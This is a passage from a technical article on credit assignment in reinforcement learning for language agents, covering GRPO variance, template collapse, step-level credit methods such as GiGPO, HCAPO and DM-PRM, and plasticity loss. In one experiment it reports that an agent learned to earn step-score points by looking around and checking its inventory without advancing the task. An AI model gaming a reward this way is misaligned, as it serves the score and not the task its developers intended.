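Zhang claims that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than for a question the model answers in one turn. This figure refers to the variance of the gradient, on the argument that it grows in proportion to the number of turns. The standard deviation, the more usual measure of noise, grows tenfold, but averaging the noise down to the one-turn level still takes 100 times as many attempts.

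The comparison also counts an entire mathematical answer as one action, although training treats each token as one. The survey's own figures look different in tokens:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| ALFWorld, WebShop | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| WebArena | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench (repairing software) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
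| OSWorld | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

An OSWorld attempt has 50 to 100 times as many turns as a competition answer, but only about 20 to 30 times as many tokens, and the environment supplies some of those. A WebShop attempt is no longer than a competition answer. GRPO already works in mathematics, where it spreads one reward over more than 10,000 tokens.

Later in the survey, Zhang makes the better-supported claim that there is no universal multiplier based on length alone, because the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the steps relate to one another. Measurements on control tasks suggest that variance growing in proportion to length is a reasonable rule of thumb, but nobody has measured this for a language model over 100 turns.

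### At most one bit per attempt

The problem can also be put in terms of information. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail reward has two possible values, so it can never carry more than one bit, however long the attempt was. If one answer is more likely, it carries less:

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

In the model without recovery, the result of a 20-step attempt carries 0.94 bits of information, a 50-step attempt 0.39 and a 100-step attempt 0.05. A developer learns almost nothing from a failed attempt at a task when nearly all attempts fail.

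Suppose exactly one of 100 steps is at fault, and each is equally likely to be the one. Identifying it takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits of information. That requires at least seven attempts if each result provides one bit, and at least 127 if each provides 0.05 bits. Real training needs far more, because GRPO does not choose its attempts to isolate the fault.

A graded reward can carry more information. For example, a reward equal to the fraction of five criteria that an attempt met has six possible values, so it can carry up to 2.6 bits. The limit on information applies only to the reward, not to the pages and error messages the agent saw.

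### Slow attempts and long inputs

More attempts would reduce the noise, but each attempt at a long task takes a lot of computation. Wei and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete tasks in a computer terminal, allowing up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens per attempt. Their largest runs used 2,048 attempts for each of 200 updates, or about 410,000 attempts per run. Generating the attempts took about 80% of the computing time in the GRPO runs, not counting time on the processors that ran the commands.

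Attempts also finish at different times. To avoid leaving chips idle until the slowest attempt ends, Wei and colleagues let training use attempts from versions of the model up to four updates old. This saves time but violates the variance proof's assumption that the data comes from the current policy. Older data can also slow learning. In 2025 experiments on small games, agents learned faster from fresh attempts than from attempts reused for five or ten updates.

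Input length is another constraint. Yang and colleagues point out that 30 steps, each with a full screenshot, can exceed a model's 64,000-token limit. Keeping two screenshots instead of one increased the compute for a training run from about 240 to 400 GPU-hours.

### The echo trap

Training can also collapse after a promising start. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on three small games and WebShop. In Bandit, the model chooses once between two options with uncertain payoffs. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a slippery grid. The model had 0.5 billion parameters for the games and 3 billion for WebShop. Each batch contained 8 starting situations with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt could last up to 5 turns and 10 actions.

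On Bandit and Sokoban, performance rose at first and then collapsed. In Bandit, the model considered the options in varied ways early in training but later repeated the same phrases. In Sokoban, its reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 updates. Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap. Because the model trains on its own output, it reinforces phrases that happened to precede a reward until it writes little else.

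Some warning signs preceded the collapse. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task dropped sharply at update 40, while the average reward did not fall until update 90. A sudden jump in the size of the gradient usually meant the model would not recover. Training only on the starting situations with the most varied rewards helped. On Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the data delayed the collapse from update 100 to 140, and keeping 50% prevented it.

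Zhang cites the echo trap as evidence that equal credit is too noisy for long tasks, but the experiment only weakly supports that claim. Bandit has a single turn, so the collapse there cannot be due to a large number of turns. PPO, which estimates a separate advantage for each token, collapsed too, though later than GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban. On WebShop, the most realistic of the four tasks, both methods improved steadily, probably because the model succeeded often enough from the start.

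A follow-up paper, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), partly changed the diagnosis by finding that a model's reasoning can stay varied and still be unrelated to the specific task. Given the same puzzle several times, the model words its reasoning differently each time, but any of those texts would suit another puzzle equally well. The paper calls this template collapse. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, does not detect it because it compares only outputs for the same input.

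The test checks whether a piece of reasoning fits its own task better than the other tasks in the batch. With 64 tasks, reasoning that ignored the task would match the right one only 1.6% of the time. In training, this score fell well before the success rate did. Across training runs, a related score had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative. That makes it a useful but imprecise warning sign.

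Groups that carry no signal may cause template collapse. Many training methods penalize the model for drifting from a reference model and add a bonus for varied output. If all attempts at a task earn the same reward, the reward doesn't change the model, but the penalty and the bonus still do, and they push it the same way whatever the task was. Filtering out tasks whose rewards barely varied raised PPO's best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. With GRPO, it rose from 12.1% to 21.1% on Sokoban but fell from 70.9% to 67.9% on Frozen Lake. The benefit also faded when the researchers made movement in Frozen Lake almost entirely random, since varied rewards then mostly reflected luck.

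OpenWebRL discarded groups with identical rewards, and its training was stable without the penalty or the bonus. This fits the explanation, although Yang and colleagues did not test it.

### Where equal credit has worked

OpenWebRL is also good evidence that equal credit can be enough. Its agent's score on live websites rose from 52.0% to 68.4% in training that gave every step of an attempt the same advantage and raised the step limit from 15 to 30. But most attempts were much shorter than 30 steps. On Online-Mind2Web, the average fell from 14.0 steps at the start of reinforcement learning to 8.9 near the end, as the agent learned to finish sooner. The result is therefore stronger evidence for tasks of around 10 steps than for tasks of 30.

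Wei and colleagues' terminal tasks were longer, averaging 26 to 30 turns. They compared GRPO with PPO, whose extra network estimates how well an attempt is going at each point. With 128 or 512 attempts per update, PPO led by up to 5.9 percentage points. With 2,048, the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other. This is expected from the variance argument, because a larger batch averages out the noise from giving every action in an attempt equal credit. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

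In the pendulum task, the batch size GRPO needed grew quickly with the length of the task. To overtake a version of PPO that relied heavily on its extra network, GRPO needed 4 attempts per update for a 5-step task, 256 for 25 steps, and 65,536 for 200 steps. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 and took about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours instead of 342). At 2,048 attempts, GRPO took 18% to 29% less computing time than PPO. Equal credit is therefore a reasonable choice for developers who can run very large batches. The next section covers methods for developers who can't.

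The most capable models work on far longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that METR's latest update put the best models at about a working week.

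A task this long probably takes an agent hundreds of steps, though human hours don't convert directly into steps. If it took 500, a model that couldn't recover from errors would need a success rate of 99.86% per step to finish half the time. The best models must therefore make very few fatal errors or repair nearly all the errors they make. A model that succeeds half the time also gets useful rewards, because each result gives it one full bit of information. In fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts would all succeed or all fail, leaving no signal. Long tasks give a weak agent much less signal than a strong one, though the noise from hundreds of steps affects both.

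Developers have mostly not published how they train these models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the best ones learned to finish long tasks through equal credit for every step and very large batches, through rewards for individual steps, or mainly through practice on shorter tasks. Even when METR examined Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

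## Methods that give credit to individual steps

Developers who cannot run very large batches need another way to find out which steps of an attempt mattered. Of the 69 papers in Zhang's survey, 56 propose a method for dividing credit for an outcome among tokens, steps or agents. Of these methods, 31 are for agents that act in an environment, 21 are for reasoning within a single response, and 4 are for teams of agents. The main families differ in whether they estimate a step's worth from a trained network, other attempts at the same task, the agent's own hindsight, or another model.

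### Learned value functions

A value function $V(s)$ estimates the return that an agent can still expect from state $s$. If the estimate rises after an action, the action probably helped. The temporal-difference error measures this change and includes any reward that arrived with the step:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Generalised advantage estimation adds the errors of later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step:

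$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the agent shopping for a large red shirt gets a reward of 1 for a perfect purchase and 0 for any other, and it buys the medium. With invented values and $\gamma = 1$, its five steps get these advantages:

| Step | Value before the step | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
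| Search | 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.13 | −0.50 |
| Open the shirt | 0.6 | +0.20 | +0.06 | −0.60 |
| Click "red" | 0.8 | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.80 |
| Click "medium" | 0.9 | −0.60 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| Buy | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the temporal-difference error, and most of the blame falls on the click on "medium", but this works only if the network's estimates are good. With $\lambda = 1$, the later estimates cancel out and the advantage is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. This relies more on the real outcome, but every step gets blamed. Values in between are a compromise. At 0.5, the correct click on "red" still gets −0.28 because the mistake came right after it.

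The network learns from the same error. After each step, training moves $V(s_t)$ towards $r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, so each estimate is updated using the next one. This reduces noise, but a wrong estimate can spread to earlier states. The network also needs some successes. If every attempt fails, the best estimate is 0 everywhere and every step gets the same credit.

For language agents there is a further choice, whether to estimate values for tokens or for whole turns. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, did the second, because a reward at the end of a long conversation has to travel back through thousands of tokens. One token-level method took more than ten days to converge on a task in their experiments. ArCHer treats a complete command, such as a search for a black queen-sized bed, as one action. It trains a model $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the return after that action and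 a model $V(s)$ to estimate the return before it, by reducing

$$\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \big(V(s) - \bar Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the bars mark slowly updated copies. The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ then becomes the reward for the turn, and an ordinary policy gradient uses it to train the tokens.

ArCHer can learn from old attempts as well as new ones, and Zhou and colleagues report that it needed about 100 times less data than methods such as PPO. They tested it on models of up to 7 billion parameters. It requires two extra language models and their copies, so it is most useful when attempts are harder to get than computing power, for example when each one involves a person or a slow web server.

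AgentPRM also trains a network to score each step. The training labels for process reward models in mathematics often come from continuing a solution several times from each step and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. For an agent, eight continuations from each of 20 steps would require 160 more runs in the environment. AgentPRM avoids these extra runs by using temporal-difference errors and generalised advantage estimation. Zhang reports that it needed about an eighth as much data as the continuation method on tasks that included tool use and web navigation.

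A learned value function does not always beat equal credit. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld's household tasks. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO, which learns a value function, succeeded 54.4% of the time, while GRPO, which gives every step equal credit, succeeded 72.8% of the time. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80.4% to 77.6%. A small model may make a poor critic, but a badly tuned PPO run could also explain the smaller model's result.

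### Comparing steps that start from the same state

Attempts at the same task begin in the same state and often reach the same pages later, partly because agents loop back to earlier pages. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses these repeats in place of a value network. Its method, GiGPO, groups all the steps that started from the same state and compares what followed.

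Take two attempts that reach the same page of search results. In one, the agent opens the second item, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it for a reward of 1. In the other, it clicks "Next page" and never finds the product. Three steps started from the results page. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, their returns and advantages are:

| Action on the results page | Steps before the purchase | Return | Step advantage |
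|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first item | 1 | 0.95 | +0.81 |
| Open the second item | 3 | 0.86 | +0.60 |
| Next page | never bought | 0 | −1.41 |

GiGPO computes the step advantage within this group as GRPO does for whole attempts, then combines the two:

$$A_t = A^{\text{attempt}} + \omega A_t^{\text{step}}$$

where $\omega$ sets the weight of the step. The order of the three actions is right, but opening the wrong item still earns +0.60, since the agent recovered from it. Only the discount separates the two items.

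GiGPO needs no extra model or extra attempts, and the grouping added less than 0.002% to training time. But it depends on the same situation recurring. If a step is alone in its group, its score equals the group's mean, so it gets only the whole-attempt credit. On a real website, a clock, an advert or a line such as "2 rooms left" can make two visits to the same page differ, which prevents a match. Matching pages more loosely may group steps that look alike but have different histories. For example, an agent that has already found the first item out of stock should not get the same credit for opening it as one that has not.

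Groups that do form may be too small to trust. Li and colleagues give the example of eight attempts that pass through the same state. In seven, the agent chose action A, and six of those succeeded. In the other, it chose action B and succeeded. Ignoring the discount, GiGPO gives each success an advantage of 0.38 and the failure −2.65. The total is −0.38 for action A and +0.38 for action B, so training shifts the agent towards action B because of a single success, even though an action that works only half the time has a 50% chance of succeeding on one try.

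This gets worse as the agent improves, because it comes to favour one action in each state and only occasionally tries the others. In GiGPO training, the share of repeated states with such lopsided evidence rose from 9% to 28%.

Li and colleagues' remedy, evidence-calibrated policy optimization (ECPO), averages the returns for each action and pulls averages based on few tries towards the state's overall mean $\mu$. For an action tried $n$ times with average return $\bar G$, the new estimate is

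$$\frac{n\bar G + 2\mu}{n + 2}$$

Action B's estimate falls from 1 to 0.92, and action A's rises from 0.857 to 0.861. In the example, this change hardly helps by itself. ECPO then divides by the spread of the estimates, which has also shrunk, and gives action B an advantage of 1.34.

What protects the agent is a weight that multiplies the step advantage. It is roughly the share of the variation in returns that the choice of action explains. Here the choice explains only 2%, so action B's advantage drops to about 0.03. (ECPO also applies a reliability threshold at some states, which this calculation leaves out.)

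With the 1.5B model, ECPO succeeded on 92.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 87.5% for GiGPO. Even with ten attempts per task, GiGPO reached only 90.6%, while ECPO used eight. But ECPO did worse than GiGPO on tasks where the agent had to handle two objects, succeeding on 81.7% compared with 91.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that GiGPO's original signal was already good on these tasks.

### Looking back from the outcome

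Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, need no repeated states. Their method, HCAPO, asks how much more likely an action looks once the outcome is known. For an attempt of $T$ steps with final reward $R$, the credit for step $t$ is

$$Q_t = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t} R, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, \text{outcome})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the agent assigned to the action when it acted, and $h$ is the probability of that action given the outcome. If the agent had a 10% chance of opening a product, and that chance rises to 50% given that the attempt ended with the right purchase, $\rho$ is 5. The probability of clicking "Buy now" might rise only from 95% to 96%, which makes $\rho$ about 1.01, because the agent would have clicked it anyway.

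To estimate $h$, HCAPO runs the same model on each step again, with the successful result added to the prompt, and records the probability the model gives to the action it took. HCAPO then compares these step credits across attempts and adds the result to GRPO's advantage. In successful attempts, it discards negative step credits so that a doubtful estimate cannot count against the attempt. The method requires one more pass through the text of every step, but no new attempts.

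In practice, HCAPO does not compute the ratio in the formula. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) point out in *RELACE* that HCAPO divides each hindsight probability by the average for the attempt and never uses the original probability. For an attempt with only the two actions above, the average is 0.73. The obvious click on "Buy now" gets 1.32 and the choice of product gets 0.68, which reverses their order. RELACE computes both probabilities and combines their ratio with GiGPO's comparison of steps from the same state. With a 1.5B model, it reached 96.35% on ALFWorld, 9.35 points above the published figure for HCAPO. The HCAPO figure comes from another paper's training run, so it's unclear how much of the difference the corrected ratio explains.

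Both methods multiply by the final reward, so every step in a failed attempt gets a hindsight credit of 0, however the model rates it in retrospect. They can identify the useful steps in a successful attempt but not the mistake that caused a failure. Zhang adds that knowing the outcome does not separate luck from skill. A model told that an attempt succeeded may justify a step that contributed nothing.

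### Asking another model about each step

A failed attempt often contains good steps, and a reader can usually spot them. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, hand this job to a commercial model called Jev 1.13, which answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. It is a narrower task than judging whether a whole attempt succeeded. Their method, DM-PRM, sends Jev the task and the log of a finished attempt, then asks of each step whether it made progress. If the answer for a step is $p$, its advantage becomes

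$$A = A^{\text{RL}} + w\,\frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}$$

where $A^{\text{RL}}$ is the advantage from GRPO or a similar method, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that task, and $w$ is a weight.

Steps receive this credit even when every attempt at a task fails, as happened for 9 of the 16 tasks in the first round of ALFWorld training and 14 of 16 on WebShop. In those failed ALFWorld attempts, the agent went somewhere new or handled an object in only 21% of steps, but these made up 93% of the top tenth of steps by credit.

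Adding DM-PRM to GRPO with a 1.5B model raised success on ALFWorld from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms like those in training, and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms. On WebShop, success rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. The trained agent searched new places instead of returning to places it had already been. The questions cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run and took under 2% of the run's time. Training finished sooner than with GRPO alone because attempts became shorter.

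Poorly chosen step scores can make an agent worse, as one of Fan and colleagues' experiments shows. They replaced Jev with a simple rule that scored a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step, and 1 otherwise. The agent learned to look around and check what it was carrying, which earned points without advancing the task. After 60 rounds it succeeded on 11.4% of tasks, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with Jev's scores.

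The other failure happened on WebShop, with Jev's own scores. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average and searches 0.46. Each score was fair for its step, but training compared all steps with one another, so the agent learned to search more and buy less. Within three rounds, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 attempts. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. They also cut the weight $w$ from 1 to 0.3.

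A developer would have to check for this in each new environment by looking at the average score for each kind of action before training starts. DM-PRM also depends on a closed service. Fan and colleagues do not know what data Jev was trained on, so that data could have included ALFWorld or WebShop.

### Mixing the two kinds of credit

GiGPO adds whole-attempt and step credit in the same proportion everywhere. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which changes the proportion from step to step. It starts from the surprise $H_t$ of each response, the average negative log-probability of its tokens, and divides this by the average surprise in the attempt, $\bar H$:

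$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A^{\text{attempt}} + \lambda_t\,A_t^{\text{step}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \min\!\Big(0.5 + 0.25\,\frac{H_t}{\bar H},\; 1\Big)$$

This $\lambda_t$ is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in generalised advantage estimation. A response of average surprise gets 75% step credit, and one at least twice as surprising gets 100%. The reasoning is that a surprising response often means the agent was choosing between several actions, and the choice may have mattered. But a response can also be surprising because of its wording. The paper's proof that surprise favours step credit assumes a limit on how much the wording varies for the same action.

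GACA reuses probabilities that training has already computed and takes 0.09 seconds of a 372-second round. Its controls on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model are more informative than its headline score, because they all use the same two kinds of credit:

| Mixture | Success |
|---|---|
| Whole-attempt credit only | 85.9% |
| Step credit only | 84.6% |
| Half of each throughout | 93.1% |
| 75% step credit throughout | 92.4% |
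| GACA's weights, shuffled among the steps | 88.5% |
| GACA | 96.9% |

Step credit alone did slightly worse than whole-attempt credit alone, and an even mixture did far better than either. Most of the benefit comes from combining the two, and GACA's adjustment adds another 3.8 points, or about five of the 128 test tasks. GACA trained only one model of each size and reported each model's best checkpoint, chosen by success on the test tasks. The controls followed the same procedure, but a 3.8-point gain is small enough that a second training run might not reproduce it.

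### The reported gains

The table shows success rates in percent before and after each method was applied. For HCAPO on the smaller model, it uses the results that Chakrabarti and Indurthi quote, which have no starting figure. The table omits ArCHer and AgentPRM because their main results are reductions in the amount of data needed.

| Method | Compared with | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
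|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | GRPO | 72.8 → 86.7 | 56.8 → 67.4 | 77.6 → 90.8 | 66.1 → 75.2 |
| HCAPO | GRPO | 87.0 | 68.5 | 77.6 → 91.4 | 66.1 → 73.8 |
| ECPO | GiGPO | 87.5 → 92.7 | 64.6 → 71.9 | 90.8 → 91.9 | 72.4 → 74.7 |
| DM-PRM | GRPO | 66.3 → 90.0 | 59.1 → 72.2 | not tested | not tested |
| GACA | GiGPO | 86.7 → 96.9 | 67.4 → 81.0 | 90.8 → 98.2 | 75.2 → 83.6 |

GiGPO's scores vary too much between papers for the last column of arrows to rank the methods reliably. With a 1.5B model on ALFWorld, different papers report 86.3%, 86.7%, 87.5%, 90.9% and 93.3% for GiGPO. This spread of 7 points is larger than most of the gaps between the newer methods. The 93.3% comes from a later version of the training software, with four earlier steps in the agent's input instead of two.

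The papers also report scores after different amounts of training. DM-PRM's scores are from the end of 150 rounds, while GACA's best ALFWorld score with the same model came after 275 rounds, and its score at round 150 was 92.2%. Some WebShop results allow 15 steps per attempt and others 30. GACA uses published baseline scores, whereas Fan and colleagues retrained GRPO and GiGPO themselves. Their three GiGPO runs on WebShop had a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so the 3.5 points that DM-PRM added to GiGPO there could be due to chance.

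Every method in the table seems to beat equal credit on these two benchmarks, which is reasonably good evidence that step credit helps small models on tasks of up to 50 steps. How far this carries over is much less certain. WebShop is a single shop, and Fan and colleagues found that 91% of the goals in its usual validation set also occur in training. On goals the agent had never trained on, DM-PRM led GRPO by 7.8 points instead of 13.1, with one run of each. Chakrabarti and Indurthi report that an untrained GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds on 86.0% of ALFWorld tasks but only 25.3% of WebShop tasks, so a 1.5B model that scores 80% on WebShop has probably learned a good deal about how that one site works.

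*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is a rare test elsewhere. It trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer questions that need many searches. When an agent's input grows too long, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier steps that mattered. The method then compares these citations across attempts. A step gets more credit if only successful attempts cite it, more blame if only failed ones do, and no bonus if both do. Two searches count as the same step if they return largely the same documents, so the method can find matches where GiGPO, which requires identical states, would find none.

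On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit beat the strongest alternative by 8.5 points with the 8B model and 5.6 with the 32B model. The test set has only 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions. Self-Credit also led by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch, two other sets of research questions. The method includes its own way of summarising, but one baseline also used summaries, which makes it more likely that the credit itself helped.

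### What a log cannot reveal

All these methods estimate whether a step helped, and usually nobody checks the estimate against what would have happened otherwise. Zhang proves that a text log may not contain the information needed for this check, however many attempts it covers. In his example, a hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the agent's action always equals it, and the reward is always 1.

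Imagine a booking page that freezes half the time. The agent can see this in a screenshot, but the log keeps only text. Whenever the page freezes, the agent reloads it. Otherwise it carries on, and every attempt succeeds. Two very different websites would produce this same log:

| | Website A | Website B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, agent reloads (happens) | succeeds | succeeds |
| Frozen, agent carries on (never happens) | would fail | would succeed |
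| Working, agent carries on (happens) | succeeds | succeeds |
| Working, agent reloads (never happens) | would succeed | would fail |
| Average effect of reloading on success | +0.5 | −0.5 |

On website A, reloading fixes a frozen page and does no harm to a working one. On website B, a frozen page recovers by itself, and reloading a working page loses the booking. The log contains nothing that distinguishes the two websites, so no method that uses only the log, including a value network, a hindsight score and Jev, can determine whether reloading helps.

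The problem arises because the log omits something the agent reacted to. If the log held everything the agent received, and the agent sometimes reloaded and sometimes didn't in the same situation, we could estimate the average effect of reloading from many attempts. Training uses the agent's full input, and agents choose partly at random, so giving every step equal credit is right on average, even when it is very noisy. When a model scores steps from a shortened log, its scores can be wrong even when averaged over many attempts.

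The direct way to find out is to restore the exact state before the action, try something else and compare. If $z$ is that state, including its hidden parts, the effect of action $a$ relative to an alternative $a'$ is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid z, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid z, a']$$

The page is either frozen in both branches or working in both, so the hidden variable does not distort the comparison. Zhang shows that the average difference between such pairs is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$, provided that the agent continues in the same way afterwards and the same check assigns the reward. The value of $\Delta$ depends on the alternative action. For example, clicking "medium" may be worse than clicking "large" but better than leaving the site.

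It also takes a lot of computation. Distinguishing a 60% chance of success from a 50% chance with reasonable confidence takes about 200 continuations from each branch, for one step of one attempt. A more practical use is to test a method that needs less computation. A developer could restore a sample of states, measure the true effects and check whether the scores from a value network or from Jev agree with them.

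That is possible on a test copy such as ThinkingBox, where the developer controls the records. A developer cannot restore a live website, and replaying the text of an attempt does not restore the hidden state. On pages that its actions leave unchanged, the agent can sometimes nearly return to an earlier state by going back to a list of search results and opening another product a few seconds later.

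## Learning in one continuing stream

Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn in one continuing stream of experience, such as advising one person on their health for years. Such an agent can never return to an earlier state, but most methods described so far assume tasks that end and start again.

A stream such as the health agent's work never ends, so it has no final outcome that a check could score as 1 or 0. The agent also can't try again from the same starting point, so GRPO has no group of attempts to compare. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, point out that a chess player cannot ask an opponent to repeat a game move for move, and that a cook's mistake may use up the ingredients. The world also changes. Advice to cycle to work stops being useful when the user takes a job in another city, and the agent cannot reset the environment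 to restore the old commute.

### Learning before the outcome is known

A value function can learn without an ending by using the temporal-difference error from the previous section. Suppose the health agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 each morning for how well the user slept, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the user scored 0.6 every day for ever, the value would be $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. One evening the user drinks coffee late, a state the agent values at 6.0. The next morning's score is 0.4, and the agent values the new state, "tired", at 5.0. The error is

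$$\delta = 0.4 + 0.9 \times 5.0 - 6.0 = -1.1$$

With a step size of 0.1, the value of drinking coffee late falls from 6.0 to 5.89. The agent can learn the next morning because it uses the estimate of 5.0 in place of the rewards from all later days. If it added up the real rewards instead, it would have to wait 44 days before the remaining ones made up less than 1% of the total. The same error can also serve as the advantage of the agent's advice that evening, without needing other attempts.

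But the estimate for "tired" may be wrong, and the neighbour may have caused one bad night, so the agent needs many evenings to learn the effect of coffee.

Early reinforcement learning methods learned from each observation as it arrived and then discarded it. Mahmood (2025) notes in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they used linear functions or trained only the last layer of a network, with the other layers fixed. Methods that train a whole deep network usually store past experience and learn from it in batches. A network that learns only from the latest observation has two problems that stored data can hide or postpone.

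### Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn new ones

A network uses many of the same weights for different skills. If the health agent spends the winter learning about flu, the updates to its weights may overwrite what it learned about hay fever in the summer. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Loss of plasticity is when a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new, whether or not it remembers the old material.

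Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the second fault in small networks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to tell apart one pair of classes, such as cats and houses, then another, and so on for thousands of pairs. The tasks did not get harder on average. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

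In another experiment, a network's training data grew by five image classes at a time until it included 100. At first the network did better than one retrained from scratch on the same classes, because earlier learning helped. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The most relevant result for agents comes from Dohare and colleagues, who used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to train a simulated ant to walk. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the ant adapted less and less well. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. A reinforcement learning agent sees different data whenever its own behaviour changes, so its learning problem can keep changing even in a fixed environment.

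Inside these networks, many units had become dormant, meaning that they produced almost no output. Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, replaces little-used units with new ones while training goes on:

1. Train the network on the new example as usual, adjusting the weights to reduce the error.
2. Update a running score of each hidden unit's usefulness. If unit $i$ has output $h_i$ and outgoing weights $w_{ik}$, its score becomes $u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$.
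3. Count the units in each layer that are older than a set number of updates, multiply by a small replacement rate, and add the result to the layer's counter.
4. When the counter passes 1, reset the least useful of these units and subtract 1 from the counter. The reset unit gets random incoming weights, outgoing weights of 0, and an age and score of 0.

For example, a unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 adds $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ to the average in step 2. A new unit starts with outgoing weights of 0, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does. These weights also make it look useless, so the algorithm protects young units from replacement. In the 100-class experiment, the replacement rate was 0.00001 and the last layer had 512 units, so the algorithm replaced one of them about every 200 updates.

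This method removed the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment and gave the best results on the ImageNet pairs. The ant with constant friction kept improving for all 50 million steps, but in that experiment the method also needed a small penalty on large weights. This penalty is a standard technique, and on its own it prevented much of the loss in several experiments.

According to Sequoia Capital's podcast page, Sutton now goes further and considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments do not establish that, because the network kept training on the old classes in the 100-class experiment, and the researchers tested it only on the current pair of classes in the ImageNet experiment.

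### Tests on language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same fault in GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French and five other languages in turn, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded it.

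The two smallest models became slower to learn Vietnamese after the first cycle, and an 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The largest improved at first, by more than 1.5%, but it too eventually declined. Models trained on all eight languages mixed together also declined, so sudden changes of task cannot be the only cause. The researchers fitted a formula to the point at which the decline begins:

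$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.8269}$$

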